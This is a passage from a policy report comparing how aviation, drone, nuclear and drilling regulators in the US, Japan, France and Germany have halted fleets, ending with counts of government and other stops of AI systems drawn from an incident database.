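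UPS and FedEx could stop flying the MD-11 more easily because it made up about 9 percent of UPS's fleet and 4 percent of FedEx's. The manufacturer had also told them to ground it, so they would have struggled to defend flying it if another one crashed. They also knew that the FAA could order a grounding, and may have expected it to. So even though the companies acted first, it is hard to separate the effect of having few operators from the effect of legal power.

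The 737 MAX shows that having few operators isn't enough to get a fleet grounded. Three airlines flew nearly the whole US fleet, so a few executives could have agreed to stop on the day of the Ethiopian crash. American and Southwest kept flying the MAX until the FAA acted three days later. Boeing did not publicly recommend a grounding until the day of the order, and the FAA had said a day earlier that its review showed no systemic problem. The airlines' competitors were also still flying the MAX.

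### Consumer drones

The FAA has legal authority over consumer drones as well as airliners, but it has far fewer practical ways to reach drone operators than airlines. It can restrict where drones fly and penalise their pilots. But if it banned a popular model, it would have to reach hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom fly from parks and back gardens.

By November 2025, the FAA had 453,635 commercial drones and 371,334 recreational flyers on its registers, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. The recreational register lists people, so it doesn't show how many drones they own. It also misses many owners of drones that weigh 0.55 pounds or less, which recreational flyers don't have to register. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, the drone that researchers detected most often, is below that limit.

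Most drone flights don't need a controller's permission. Pilots must get authorisation to fly in controlled airspace, mainly around airports, and an automated system issued 688,716 authorisations in the first eleven months of 2025. The FAA could stop issuing them, but about 61 percent of the drone activity that researchers detected was outside the mapped areas where pilots use this system. The FAA acknowledges that operators don't have to report the number, length or location of their flights, so it surveys registered operators every year to find out.

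The FAA has tried to make drones more visible with its Remote ID rule. Most registered drones must broadcast their identity, location and altitude, and violators face fines or the loss of their pilot certificates, according to FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*. But someone has to be close enough to receive the signal, and *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by the FAA-sponsored university group ASSURE, puts the range at about ten miles or less. It also notes that the country has no consolidated detection network. A follow-up study used 166 sensors at 64 locations, according to DroneXL (2026). Flights usually last less than 35 minutes, so a pilot may have packed up before an inspector arrives.

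The evidence on compliance is patchy, but it suggests that many drone owners ignore the rules or don't know them. According to ASSURE, only 50 percent of commercial registrations and 31 percent of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment in April 2025. ASSURE also examined the altitudes of 6,037 flights and found that about 22 percent went above 400 feet, the usual legal limit. Some of those flights may have been legal, since commercial pilots can fly higher near tall structures or with special permission. But the sensors could only detect drones that were broadcasting, so the data leave out owners who ignored Remote ID altogether.

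A separate count by a drone lawyer at Rupprecht Law found that 62 percent of registered aircraft from four manufacturers appeared not to comply with Remote ID. The count covers only about 7,500 aircraft, so it is weak evidence about ordinary hobby drones. But the lawyer plausibly explains that many of the operators seem not to know the rule applies to them.

Drones do have one point of concentration, the manufacturer. The Chinese company DJI made more than 96 percent of the drones detected in the follow-up study. DroneXL reports that in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, stopped issuing new authorisations for foreign-made drones. That can keep new models off the market, but it does not ground drones people already own.

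DJI's software has more direct control over those drones. ASSURE researchers noticed that flights above the legal limit of 400 feet stayed below about 1,640 feet, the default maximum in a DJI app. Owners can find software online to remove the cap, but few seem to have done so. The default setting appears to have restrained pilots who were ignoring the law, and DJI could perhaps use software to enforce a wider flight ban if it were willing. But it recently removed its geofencing, the software restrictions that kept its drones out of protected areas.

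## How can a nuclear regulator idle many reactors at once?

A power reactor is much easier for officials to find than a drone because it stays on one site for decades and, in the United States, its owner needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run it. But each reactor has its own licence, so the NRC can't shut down a whole type by suspending one shared certificate, the way the FAA grounded the DC-10. It has to work out which reactors share a problem and issue an order for each one, as it did with five reactors in March 1979, less than three months before the DC-10 grounding. Japan and France later idled many reactors in other ways.

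### What an operating licence allows

An operating licence permits a named company to run a particular reactor. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Subsequent Renewed Facility Operating License* for Unit 1 of the Surry power station in Virginia allows the Virginia Electric and Power Company to run that reactor until 25 May 2052. The company may not run the core above 2,587 megawatts of heat, and it must follow approved technical, fire protection and security plans. The licence is also subject to all NRC orders "now or hereafter in effect", so a later shutdown order binds the company without any new agreement. Unit 2 has a separate licence.

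The U.S. Code's *License required* section makes it unlawful to possess or use a reactor without a licence. Its *Inalienability of licenses* section bars a licence holder from transferring the licence without the NRC's consent. The NRC therefore always knows who is responsible for a reactor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can modify, suspend or revoke a licence on several grounds, listed in its *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause*. Some involve misconduct, such as making a false statement in the application or breaking a rule. But the NRC can also act on newly discovered conditions that would have justified refusing the licence, even if the owner has done nothing wrong. For example, it may be able to act if engineers learn ten years after licensing that a pipe could break in an earthquake.

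The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further than aviation law in one respect. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the NRC can take back a reactor's nuclear material after revoking its licence. In cases of extreme importance to safety or national defence, it can enter and operate the plant, but must pay the owner for its use. It can also have a reactor kept running after revoking its licence if the public needs the electricity.

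### Orders that bind before the hearing

Suspending a licence could take a long time, because the Act entitles anyone whose interests are affected to a hearing on request. The NRC's main way to avoid this delay is to issue an immediately effective order under 10 CFR 2.202, its rule on orders. Any order must set out the violations or "potentially hazardous conditions" that justify it. The recipient has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a hearing. Normally, the recipient can challenge the order before it takes effect. But the NRC can make an order take effect immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful.

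Since 1962, federal nuclear rules have allowed regulators to issue orders that take effect immediately, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015). The NRC's authority to issue orders comes from section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies generally, expressly permits orders with immediate effect.

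Since 1992, the recipient has been able to ask for an early ruling on whether the order should stay in effect during the hearing. It must offer evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error." NRC staff must then persuade a presiding officer that they have adequate evidence, which can be less than they would need to win the full case. The officer generally decides within 15 days but cannot pause the order in the meantime. Even if the recipient wins, the order stays in effect until the commissioners decide otherwise.

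A nuclear regulator is in a stronger position than the FAA was in 1979, when a judge at a separate agency, the NTSB, nearly ended the DC-10 suspension. A reactor owner must first challenge a shutdown order inside the agency that issued it. The owner may eventually reach a court, but the reactor stays off in the meantime.

### The error in the pipe calculations

The 1979 shutdown began when valves in an emergency cooling system at Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania turned out to be heavier than their manufacturer's drawings showed. Stone & Webster, the engineering firm that had designed the plant, recalculated the pipe stresses with a newer computer program and in some places got much higher results than before.

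The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) traces the difference to SHOCK 2, a part of the older program. An earthquake shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically. The program calculated the loads from each kind of shaking separately, then added them with their plus and minus signs. If horizontal shaking produced a load of +10 on a pipe and vertical shaking produced −8, the program would give a total of 2, as if the two loads always partly cancelled.

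In an earthquake the loads change direction repeatedly, so at some moment both may push the pipe the same way. Engineers can allow for this by adding the loads without their signs, which gives 18, or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 12.8. Adding the loads with their signs is safe only in a far more complex analysis that follows them from moment to moment.

The mistake mattered because it could affect several safety systems at once. Plants have backups in case a safety system fails, but an earthquake shakes all of them, and the same program had understated the loads on many of their pipes. An earthquake could break a pipe and damage the emergency cooling meant to deal with the break.

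It took more than four months to find the error. In a letter to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) began its chronology with Stone & Webster's first warning to Beaver Valley in October 1978. The plant's operator, Duquesne Light, blamed a hand-calculation method, then reported that the stresses were acceptable. In December it told the NRC that it had satisfactorily completed the corrections. But an NRC inspector had asked in early November whether the problem was confined to Beaver Valley, and he kept telephoning for information. NRC staff still expected both programs to be sound when they met the companies on 8 March 1979 and discovered how the older one added the loads.

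### How the five reactors closed

The NRC asked Stone & Webster and learned that the firm had used SHOCK 2 for four other reactors: Surry 1 and 2, Maine Yankee, and FitzPatrick in New York. The five reactors shared a design firm and its software, although four different companies operated them and they were of two basic types. FitzPatrick was a boiling water reactor, and the others were pressurized water reactors.

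On 9 March the NRC sent three staff members to Stone & Webster's offices in Boston, and Duquesne Light stopped producing power at Beaver Valley. Stone & Webster ran the new calculations on its computer full-time. Engineers had thought only the pipe supports were affected, but by 11 March the results showed problems with the pipes too. The next day the NRC warned all the owners that a decision was coming.

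The NRC issued the orders on 13 March with the commissioners' agreement. In the two orders for Surry, Denton (1979), head of the agency's reactor regulation office, gave the company 48 hours to bring Unit 1 to cold shutdown, meaning the chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water is below boiling point. Unit 2, already off for repairs, had to stay off. The owners scheduled all five reactors to be at or below 200°F by 10:40 p.m. on 15 March, a week after the NRC had found the error.

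At most three of the five reactors were still producing power when the orders arrived. The owners of Surry 2 and Beaver Valley could no longer decide for themselves when to restart, much as UPS and FedEx could not after the MD-11 directive.

NRC staff had seen calculations showing overstressed pipes at Beaver Valley, but not at Surry. For Surry, Denton relied on Stone & Webster's statement that it had used the same version of the same program, so "a similar problem may be anticipated." The FAA similarly relied on a shared design when it extended the MD-11 grounding to the DC-10.

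The NRC hadn't found every reactor with this kind of error. On 14 April it sent the rest of the industry a bulletin, *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979). Early replies indicated that about two dozen operating plants had used some form of the faulty addition, half of them extensively. The NRC told Congress that the owners of these plants had to plan new evaluations and upgrade equipment where necessary, but it did not mention further closures. A regulator that has to compile its own list of affected reactors can order a halt only at those it has identified.

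### Milder measures and the cost of replacement power

Stone & Webster's representatives told Congress that the NRC could have let the reactors keep running if they reduced power, kept an earthquake watch or added staff. The NRC replied that lower power would not reduce the temperature and pressure that stressed the pipes, and that nobody could forecast earthquakes well enough for a watch to help. Extra staff would not make the pipes stronger, and operators could already shut the plant down from the control room.

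The shutdown was expensive. Together the five reactors could generate about 4,107 megawatts, according to the Fort Myers News-Press' *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979). A month later Kenneke (1979), in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, put the cost of replacement power at about $160,000 a day for Beaver Valley and $450,000 a day for Maine Yankee. Much of the replacement power came from burning oil.

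NRC lawyers advised that the agency had "no authority or competence to consider broad economic factors", such as the country's greater need for imported oil. The agency could consider costs when deciding whether to require safety measures beyond the necessary minimum. It could also let reactors run before the owners had finished repairs, but only if it found no undue risk to the public. This made the decision simpler, because officials had to judge whether the reactors were safe enough without having to show that the halt was worth the money.

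Spare electricity also made the decision easier, because a shutdown was not expected to cause blackouts. Even without Maine Yankee, and after allowing for planned maintenance elsewhere, New England expected to have nearly 2,900 megawatts more than it needed that summer.

The NRC was arguably too cautious. Its own seismologists estimated that an earthquake of the size a plant should be able to keep running through would strike each site only once every 200 to 400 years, so the chance of one at a given site during a two-month shutdown was below one in a thousand. But Kenneke noted that neither the owners nor the NRC staff were weighing this risk against the cost of the shutdown, partly because predicting what a severe earthquake would do to a plant was extremely difficult.

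### What the owners could do about the orders

The NRC had issued "orders to show cause", which required each owner to explain why it should not have to repeat the calculations, make any necessary repairs and keep its reactor off until it had finished. Each owner had 20 days to answer or request a hearing. If an owner did not answer, Denton could suspend activities under its licence without further notice.

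FitzPatrick's owner asked the NRC to withdraw its order immediately, arguing that the area had few earthquakes and that similar Japanese reactors had withstood earthquakes well. The reactor was still off in mid-April, and Kenneke didn't expect it to restart before late May.

Maine Yankee's owner answered the order, and nobody asked for a hearing, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Termination of Order to Show Cause* (1979). After repeating the calculations, the owner had to strengthen only two pipe supports, by welding stiffeners to their base plates. Denton ended the order on 24 May, 72 days after issuing it. The agency lifted another of the March orders on 22 August.

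The owners seem to have had a practical reason to avoid hearings. When their calculations gave bad results, they kept refining them rather than committing to new hardware. Kenneke thought they feared that a physical change to the plant would require a hearing before restart and prolong the shutdown. Although a hearing before an ordinary suspension delays the regulator, a hearing after shutdown costs the owner hundreds of thousands of dollars for each day it delays the restart.

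The pending cases also gave the NRC some protection from political pressure. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told a congressman that officials had to be careful about discussing the merits with Congress. If congressional pressure influenced the final order, a court might send it back.

The law allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close more than five reactors. On 29 March 1979, the day after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power asked it to suspend the licence of every pressurized water reactor, the most common American type. Nearly eight months later, the NRC promised only, in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979), to decide "within a reasonable time." In 1983 the commissioners ordered another group of five reactors to close within 30 days because of corroded and cracked cooling pipes, according to The Christian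 Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*.

### Japan: stopping for inspection and not restarting

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, almost all of Japan's reactors stopped without a general shutdown order. Japanese law required operators to stop each reactor for a periodic inspection within about 13 months of completing the last one. The operator did the maintenance, government inspectors tested the reactor, and it then ran on trial for several weeks. After a final test, the responsible minister issued a certificate and normal operation resumed.

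Japan had 54 power reactors before the Fukushima accident. Some were already off for inspection, and the earthquake automatically shut down eleven more. In May 2011, the government asked the owner of the Hamaoka plant to close it. The remaining reactors could legally keep running, but each had to shut down for inspection over the following year, and operators could not get agreement to restart them. The last one, Tomari 3 in Hokkaido, stopped on 5 May 2012, almost 14 months after the accident.

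The inspections worked as a chokepoint. Each reactor regularly reached a point where it was already off and its operator needed other people's cooperation to bring it back. Only some of that cooperation was a legal requirement:

| What an operator needed in 2011–12 | Status |
|---|---|
| Government tests and the minister's certificate | Required by law |
| A "stress test" estimating how the reactor would withstand a larger earthquake or tsunami | Government policy from July 2011, not a condition in the law |
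| Approval by the prime minister and other ministers | A political decision, not a condition in the law |
| Consent of the prefecture's governor and the host town | Custom, supported by safety agreements between utilities and local governments |

A prefectural governor could not suspend a reactor's licence or legally order a running reactor to stop. But utilities waited for the governor's consent before restarting a reactor, because they would have to deal with the prefecture for decades and few ministers wanted to override local officials soon after a nuclear disaster. Government policy could also undo consent already given. In July 2011 the mayor of Genkai, in southern Japan, agreed to a restart, then withdrew consent within days because the government had announced the stress tests.

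Parliament later gave the halt a firmer legal basis. In 2012 it created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and in July 2013 new safety standards took effect for existing reactors as well as new ones. To restart a reactor, an operator now needed the authority's approval for its design changes, detailed construction plans and operating safety rules. The governor's consent was still required only by custom.

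### France: one operator and repeated designs

In 2016 Électricité de France (EDF) ran all 58 French power reactors. They belonged to a few standardised series, the largest of which had 34 reactors. A regulator could get information about the fleet from one operator, and a problem in one reactor was a good reason to look at others.

The problem in this case was too much carbon in large steel parts. As a big block of steel cools, carbon can concentrate in some areas. If the manufacturer doesn't remove these areas, cracks can spread more easily through the finished part. In 2015 the French nuclear safety authority, then called ASN, announced that tests had found such areas in the reactor vessel of Flamanville 3, then under construction. It then had EDF check whether parts of its operating reactors could have the same problem.

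EDF reviewed its manufacturing records and identified 18 reactors with suspect steam generators. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The suspect part was the rounded steel bottom, through which the reactor's water enters and leaves. France's Creusot Forge and the Japan Casting and Forging Corporation had made these parts.

EDF tested many of the 18 reactors while they were already off for maintenance or refuelling. On 18 October 2016, ASN ordered EDF to test the remaining five, which had Japanese-made parts, within three months. This meant stopping them earlier than planned. EDF could choose the dates within that period, but it had to satisfy ASN that the steel was strong enough before restarting them. At times that autumn about a third of the French fleet was off, including reactors undergoing ordinary maintenance.

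ASN could also suspend a plant's operation if it found a serious and imminent risk, so EDF had good reason to cooperate. But the arrangement relied heavily on EDF, which held the records, carried out the tests and argued for the restarts. It would have worked less well if EDF had hidden a problem or failed to notice one. Standardisation also made shutdowns more disruptive. Nuclear power supplied nearly three-quarters of France's electricity, so a fault in a common part could threaten the national supply. The NRC, by contrast, had closed five of 70 licensed reactors in regions with power to spare.

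### Withdrawing permission, letting it lapse or instructing one operator

Withdrawing permission was the fastest of the three methods. In the American case, the reactors reached cold shutdown within two days of the orders. But officials had to sign an order and state their reasons, and an order without sound legal grounds can fail in court, as happened with Germany's 2011 moratorium on older reactors.

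Letting permission lapse requires less of officials than ordering a shutdown. In Japan, reactors stopped on dates the law had already set, and anyone whose agreement the operator needed could prolong the halt by doing nothing. An operator also has less to appeal when nobody has issued an order. But this method is slower, because a reactor that has just passed its inspection can run for another year. It also works only if operators must renew their permission often. American reactors stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months, but their owners don't normally need new permission to restart, and the Surry 1 licence lasts until 2052.

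A regulator can stagger a halt more easily when it has only one operator to instruct. ASN could set one deadline and let EDF decide which reactor to stop first and how to maintain the electricity supply. The NRC had to deal with four companies and was not supposed to plan around their customers' electricity supply. With only one operator, though, the regulator has no other company's records or test results for comparison.

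## What happens when the legal power is missing, disputed or ends at the border?

The American regulators who grounded the DC-10 and closed five reactors in 1979 could cite a statute that allowed it. Other officials have halted reactors, drilling rigs and foreign aircraft with weaker legal authority or none. In each case below, the operators stopped anyway. Where a court ruled against the government, the ruling came too late or changed too little to get the machines running again.

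### Hamaoka: a request with no law behind it

On 6 May 2011, eight weeks after the Fukushima accident, Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, announced that he had asked Chubu Electric Power to stop every reactor at its Hamaoka plant. A government body had estimated an 87 percent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 in the region within 30 years. Kan wanted the reactors off until the company had built a seawall and other defences.

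When a reporter asked about the legal basis, Kan replied that the law did not provide for him to give such an order and that he had "simply made a request," according to the transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. He said he would keep trying to persuade Chubu if it refused.

Chubu had reasons to refuse. Hamaoka was its only nuclear plant, and the company had announced on 28 April that it would restart one of the reactors in July to secure the summer's electricity supply, according to the news report *Kan asks that Hamaoka nuke plant shut down*. The three usable reactors could generate about 3,473 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down*. The company also insisted that the reactors were already safe. It calculated that a tsunami there would reach at most 6 metres, and the plant stands 6 to 8 metres above sea level, behind sand dunes 10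 to 15 metres high.

Chubu's board met on Saturday 7 May without reaching a decision. It agreed to the shutdown on Monday, although this would leave electricity tight in a region with Toyota, Honda and Suzuki factories, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Chubu Electric agrees to shut Hamaoka nuke plant* (2011). Chubu stopped the two running reactors by the end of that week and kept the third, which was already off for inspection, shut down. Kan had issued no order that the company could challenge in court. Chubu had to replace the lost electricity itself, and it would probably have struggled to recover the cost after agreeing to stop. None of the three reactors had restarted by the end of 2025.

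Kan could not legally order the reactors to stop, but Shine's *Japan reactor shutdown decision delayed* described his non-binding request as "a virtual order". The nuclear safety agency, which was part of Kan's government, had a great deal of influence over when the reactors could restart, which helps explain the description. After Kan's announcement, the agency sent Chubu its own request, listing protective measures such as extra diesel generators and spare parts for the seawater pumps. World Nuclear News expected the company to need many months to do the work and satisfy the agency.

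### Germany: a power that did not fit the case

The German government did claim a legal power. On 15 March 2011, four days after the earthquake in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of the states concerned agreed to take Germany's seven oldest reactors off the grid for three months. German states supervise nuclear plants on the federal government's behalf, so the next day the federal environment ministry asked them to issue the shutdown orders. It told them to use section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, according to Lang and Lang (2016), in *EnBW*.

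Section 19(3) lets a regulator halt a plant whose condition could endanger life, health or property through radiation. A suspicion of danger is enough, according to the KGV-Rundbrief (2011), a German newsletter, but practically nobody thought the reactors were actually dangerous. The ministry argued that their age and the events in Japan justified a suspicion. It had found nothing newly wrong with any German reactor, so its case was weaker than that of the American regulators in 1979, who could point to cracked parts and faulty calculations.

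Specialists in the state of Hesse, which supervised the Biblis plant, also had doubts. The Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), a state parliamentary inquiry report, describes how the head of the nuclear department, Guntram Finke, told the minister that he would rather not sign the orders. A more senior official signed them instead. The ministry also skipped the formal hearing it was required to give the plant's owner, RWE.

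RWE received the orders by fax at 12:51 p.m. on 18 March and took Biblis A off the grid at 10:21 that night. Biblis B was already off for maintenance, and its order barred RWE from restarting it. Another owner, EnBW, had shut its two reactors on 16 and 17 March.

RWE could have kept Biblis A running by suing. Under German law, a suit against an order like this one suspended it unless the authority had separately ordered immediate enforcement, and Hesse had not. Finke later testified that a two-line filing would have been enough. Shortly before the orders went out, he had asked the plant's manager whether RWE would go to court or shut the reactor down, and the manager said it would shut the reactor down.

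RWE sued two weeks later, on 1 April, which suspended the orders. Hesse wrote to the company the same day that it could legally run Biblis A. But the state required notice before RWE heated the reactor's cooling circuit, and warned that it would order immediate enforcement if the company tried to restart. RWE never tried. Experts estimated that the idle reactor cost it about €1 million a day in profit, according to a Spiegel Online article quoted in the inquiry's report. The article also suggested that RWE wanted Hesse to issue the stricter order, because shareholders might sue the company if it left a reactor idle by choice.

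RWE may have had little to gain from restarting. It had scheduled more than seven months of maintenance on Biblis A from 17 June, and its chief executive testified that a reactor begins earning money only days or weeks after start-up. The orders expired in June, and on 6 August a new law closed Biblis and the other old reactors for good.

### What the German courts decided, and who paid

The Hesse administrative court ruled in February 2013, almost two years after Biblis A had stopped, that the orders were unlawful for two independent reasons. The ministry had not properly heard RWE, and it had no valid grounds under section 19(3) because the conditions for using the power were absent, the ministry had not exercised its discretion properly, and the shutdown was disproportionate. When Hesse tried to appeal, the Federal Administrative Court upheld the result that December because of the missing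 hearing alone. It never decided whether section 19(3) could support a moratorium like this one. A future government could fix the hearing problem by giving owners a few days to comment, but it still wouldn't know whether the power was broad enough for such a moratorium.

The shutdown was expensive for the owners. Together with an eighth reactor that was already off, the affected plants had a capacity of 8,336 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. RWE put its losses from the closure of Biblis at over €1 billion in 2011 alone. In 2014 it sued Hesse and the federal government for about €235 million over the moratorium. The first figure is much larger, presumably because it includes the permanent closure. E.ON claimed €380 million and EnBW €261 million, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*.

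EnBW lost its case in 2016. The Bonn Regional Court agreed that the shutdown order was unlawful, partly because the state ministry had simply adopted a decision that others had made. But EnBW had obeyed the order without challenging it, and Lang and Lang explain that German law does not generally let a company accept an unlawful order and then claim compensation from the state. EnBW could have avoided the loss by suing in 2011, and the court did not accept that the company's fear of losing customers or damaging its image excused it from doing so.

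The federal government later paid RWE €860 million and Vattenfall, another owner, €1,425 million, according to the federal environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium). Those payments were for the effects of the law that ended nuclear power, which was a separate dispute.

The EnBW ruling may make the next German shutdown harder. In 2011, three of the four companies obeyed the moratorium without challenging it in court. Lawyers would now have to warn a company that obeying without suing could forfeit any compensation, so it would be sensible to sue on the first day. The government would then need to order immediate enforcement and defend that order before a judge, possibly while the machines were still running.

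### The Gulf of Mexico: a power used too broadly

The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act clearly gave the US Interior Department the power to suspend offshore drilling operations that threatened serious, irreparable or immediate harm. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing eleven workers and starting a huge oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling new wells in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work on 33 wells.

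Hornbeck Offshore Services and other companies challenged the moratorium in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, rather than the oil companies that held the drilling permits. Hornbeck ran supply vessels and stood to lose business while its customers were idle. On 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the moratorium. He found that the department had not justified drawing the line at 500 feet, or explained why the failure of one rig, for reasons nobody yet fully understood, meant that every rig in deep water was an imminent danger.

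The FAA has grounded aircraft on similarly thin evidence, but those aircraft shared a certified design. The drilling rigs had different designs, owners and safety records, and mainly had water depth in common. A regulator needs to give more justification for a shutdown when it lacks a good technical category for what it is shutting down.

Feldman's injunction did not restart the drilling. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, and an oil company had little reason to resume an expensive well that it might have to abandon within weeks. On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, partly because Salazar had not shown that any drilling was likely to resume. Four days later he replaced the moratorium with a new one that covered largely the same rigs. The new moratorium defined them by their blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency,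 and came with a much fuller explanation.

Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, about seven weeks early. A federal study that September estimated that the halt would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. Feldman held the department in contempt for getting around his injunction and awarded Hornbeck more than half a million dollars in legal fees. The appeals court reversed this in 2012 because the injunction had not forbidden a new order. Feldman had issued the injunction within four weeks of the first moratorium, and its main effect was to make the government give better reasons.

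### Foreign DC-10s and Article 33

An aviation regulator has less power over foreign aircraft than over domestic ones. When the FAA grounded American DC-10s on 6 June 1979, it also barred foreign ones from US airspace. Several other governments provisionally suspended their own DC-10s' certificates soon afterwards, so there was little disagreement at first. Then representatives of 14 countries and 13 airlines approved a special inspection programme, and on 19 June Britain let its DC-10s fly again. Other European countries did the same.

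The FAA kept its ban, so a British DC-10 could legally take off from London but not land in New York. European governments asked the United States on 25 June to let the recertified aircraft in, but it refused. British Caledonian went to court two days later, and Lufthansa and Swissair followed in July.

The airlines relied on the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Article 33 requires member states to recognise an airworthiness certificate from the country where an aircraft is registered, if that country's requirements meet international minimum standards. This lets an airline fly the same aircraft to dozens of countries without each one having to inspect and approve it. Congress had also required the FAA to respect US treaties.

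The D.C. Circuit's *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981) settled the dispute in the airlines' favour. Under Article 33, the FAA could reject a foreign certificate only if the foreign country fell short of the minimum standards, and it had never alleged that. The judges also rejected the government's other justifications:

- Article 9(b) of the convention lets a country temporarily close its airspace in an emergency. The judges read this as a power to keep out all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, not one type because of doubts about its design.
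- Agreements between the United States and individual countries allowed immediate action against an airline that broke the law, or whose home country failed to maintain safety standards. The FAA had accused nobody of either. The judges recognised that such an accusation was diplomatically awkward, but wrote that a government relying on one "must grasp that nettle."
- The foreign certificates, the government argued, depended on the American type certificate, which the FAA had suspended. The judges left open whether this could ever work. It failed here because nothing showed that the foreign certificates rested on the American one, and British officials had asked for extra evidence of their own.

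The last argument might be stronger against a country that copied the FAA's approval with little checking of its own. If so, suspending a type certificate could have some legal effect abroad, but only in such countries.

The ban had ended long before the ruling, and the government had argued that this left the court nothing to decide. The judges disagreed, because the FAA could otherwise impose one short ban after another without court review. They took no position on whether the airlines could recover any money.

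### The national bans on the 737 MAX

The events of March 2019 seem to conflict with that ruling. On 12 March Britain barred the Boeing 737 MAX from its airspace, including aircraft registered elsewhere, and the European Union's regulator imposed a similar ban. Two Turkish Airlines jets bound for Britain turned back mid-flight. The United States, where the aircraft was designed and certified, still considered it safe to fly.

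The D.C. Circuit's reading of the treaty binds the FAA, but not European or Asian regulators, who may interpret Article 9 as allowing more. Many newer air services agreements also let a country suspend a foreign airline's permission immediately if safety requires it. So the bans may well have been lawful, but no court seems to have tested them. The airlines had little reason to sue, since their own regulators were grounding the MAX too, often within hours.

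The FAA's order of 13 March covered anyone flying a MAX in US territory, which would include foreign airlines. On its face, this resembles the ban that the court struck down in 1981. But the FAA was the last major regulator to act, so by 13 March hardly any foreign airline still had its home regulator's permission to fly the aircraft. The 1979 conflict became serious only when European regulators decided that their DC-10s were safe and the FAA disagreed. Article 33 therefore does little to prevent a worldwide grounding that regulators broadly support. It matters more when one country wants to keep aircraft grounded after others have let them fly again.

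Airlines may decide not to challenge a ban even when they have a legal argument against it. The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, but the European Union waited until January 2021. In the meantime, American airlines could have argued that Europe had to accept their certificates, but they mostly flew the MAX within the Americas, so they had little to gain.

### Why companies stop without a valid order

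Chubu, RWE and the Gulf drillers all stayed idle while the law allowed them to operate. Similarly, in AI, Anthropic contested the US directive of June 2026 but obeyed it, although the government had not stated its legal basis, according to Perez.

The companies in these cases may have complied because they would need the same government's approval for something else. Chubu had to satisfy the safety agency before restarting, and RWE faced the threat of immediate enforcement from a ministry that supervised everything it did at Biblis. The oil companies needed permits for their next wells. If so, the requests worked because the governments held other legal powers over the companies, even though none of those powers covered the halt itself. The cases then do not show that a government can do without standing legal authority when it has only a few companies to persuade.

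The lawsuits partly support this reply. Hornbeck needed no drilling permits, and British Caledonian got its certificates from British officials, who were on its side, so both could sue the American government at less risk than a company it licensed. RWE is a partial exception because it sued the state that supervised it, but it did so to protect its shareholders and kept the reactor off.

Dependence on the regulator can't be the whole explanation. Three of the four halts followed a disaster that had frightened the public, and the fourth followed a deadly plane crash. A company that carried on would have faced angry customers and, if something went wrong, perhaps ruinous liability. EnBW cited its customers and its image when it explained why it had not sued. The cases are too few, and the pressures too mixed, to say how much each mattered. But both explanations apply mainly to large, well-known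 companies, not to the owner of a faulty tumble dryer, who has no licence or public reputation to lose.

None of these companies refused outright, so the cases don't show what would happen if one did. In Hesse, the ministry had an enforcement order drafted, but would have had to defend it in court after its own head of nuclear supervision had declined to sign the original order.

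## Has a government ever halted an AI system?

Governments have halted AI systems, but rarely, and often with powers created for other purposes. The best count comes from Perez, who used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. His version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop his method and had the other 1,400 classified, then dropped 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

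The system was stopped in 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents. In 76 of them a private organisation withdrew it, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began producing racist messages. Government agencies ordered a stop in 58 incidents and courts in 41. Platforms or infrastructure providers cut the system off in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

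Agencies and courts together therefore stopped about 8 percent of the systems, and some of those were AI only in a loose sense. The database includes the flight software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, so the FAA's grounding order is one of the 58.

It is also hard to say what counts as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. Perez did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, although one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian.

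### Missing authority and missing technology

For each incident, Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system. Of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped it, somebody could have done so in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the necessary legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) did not exist.

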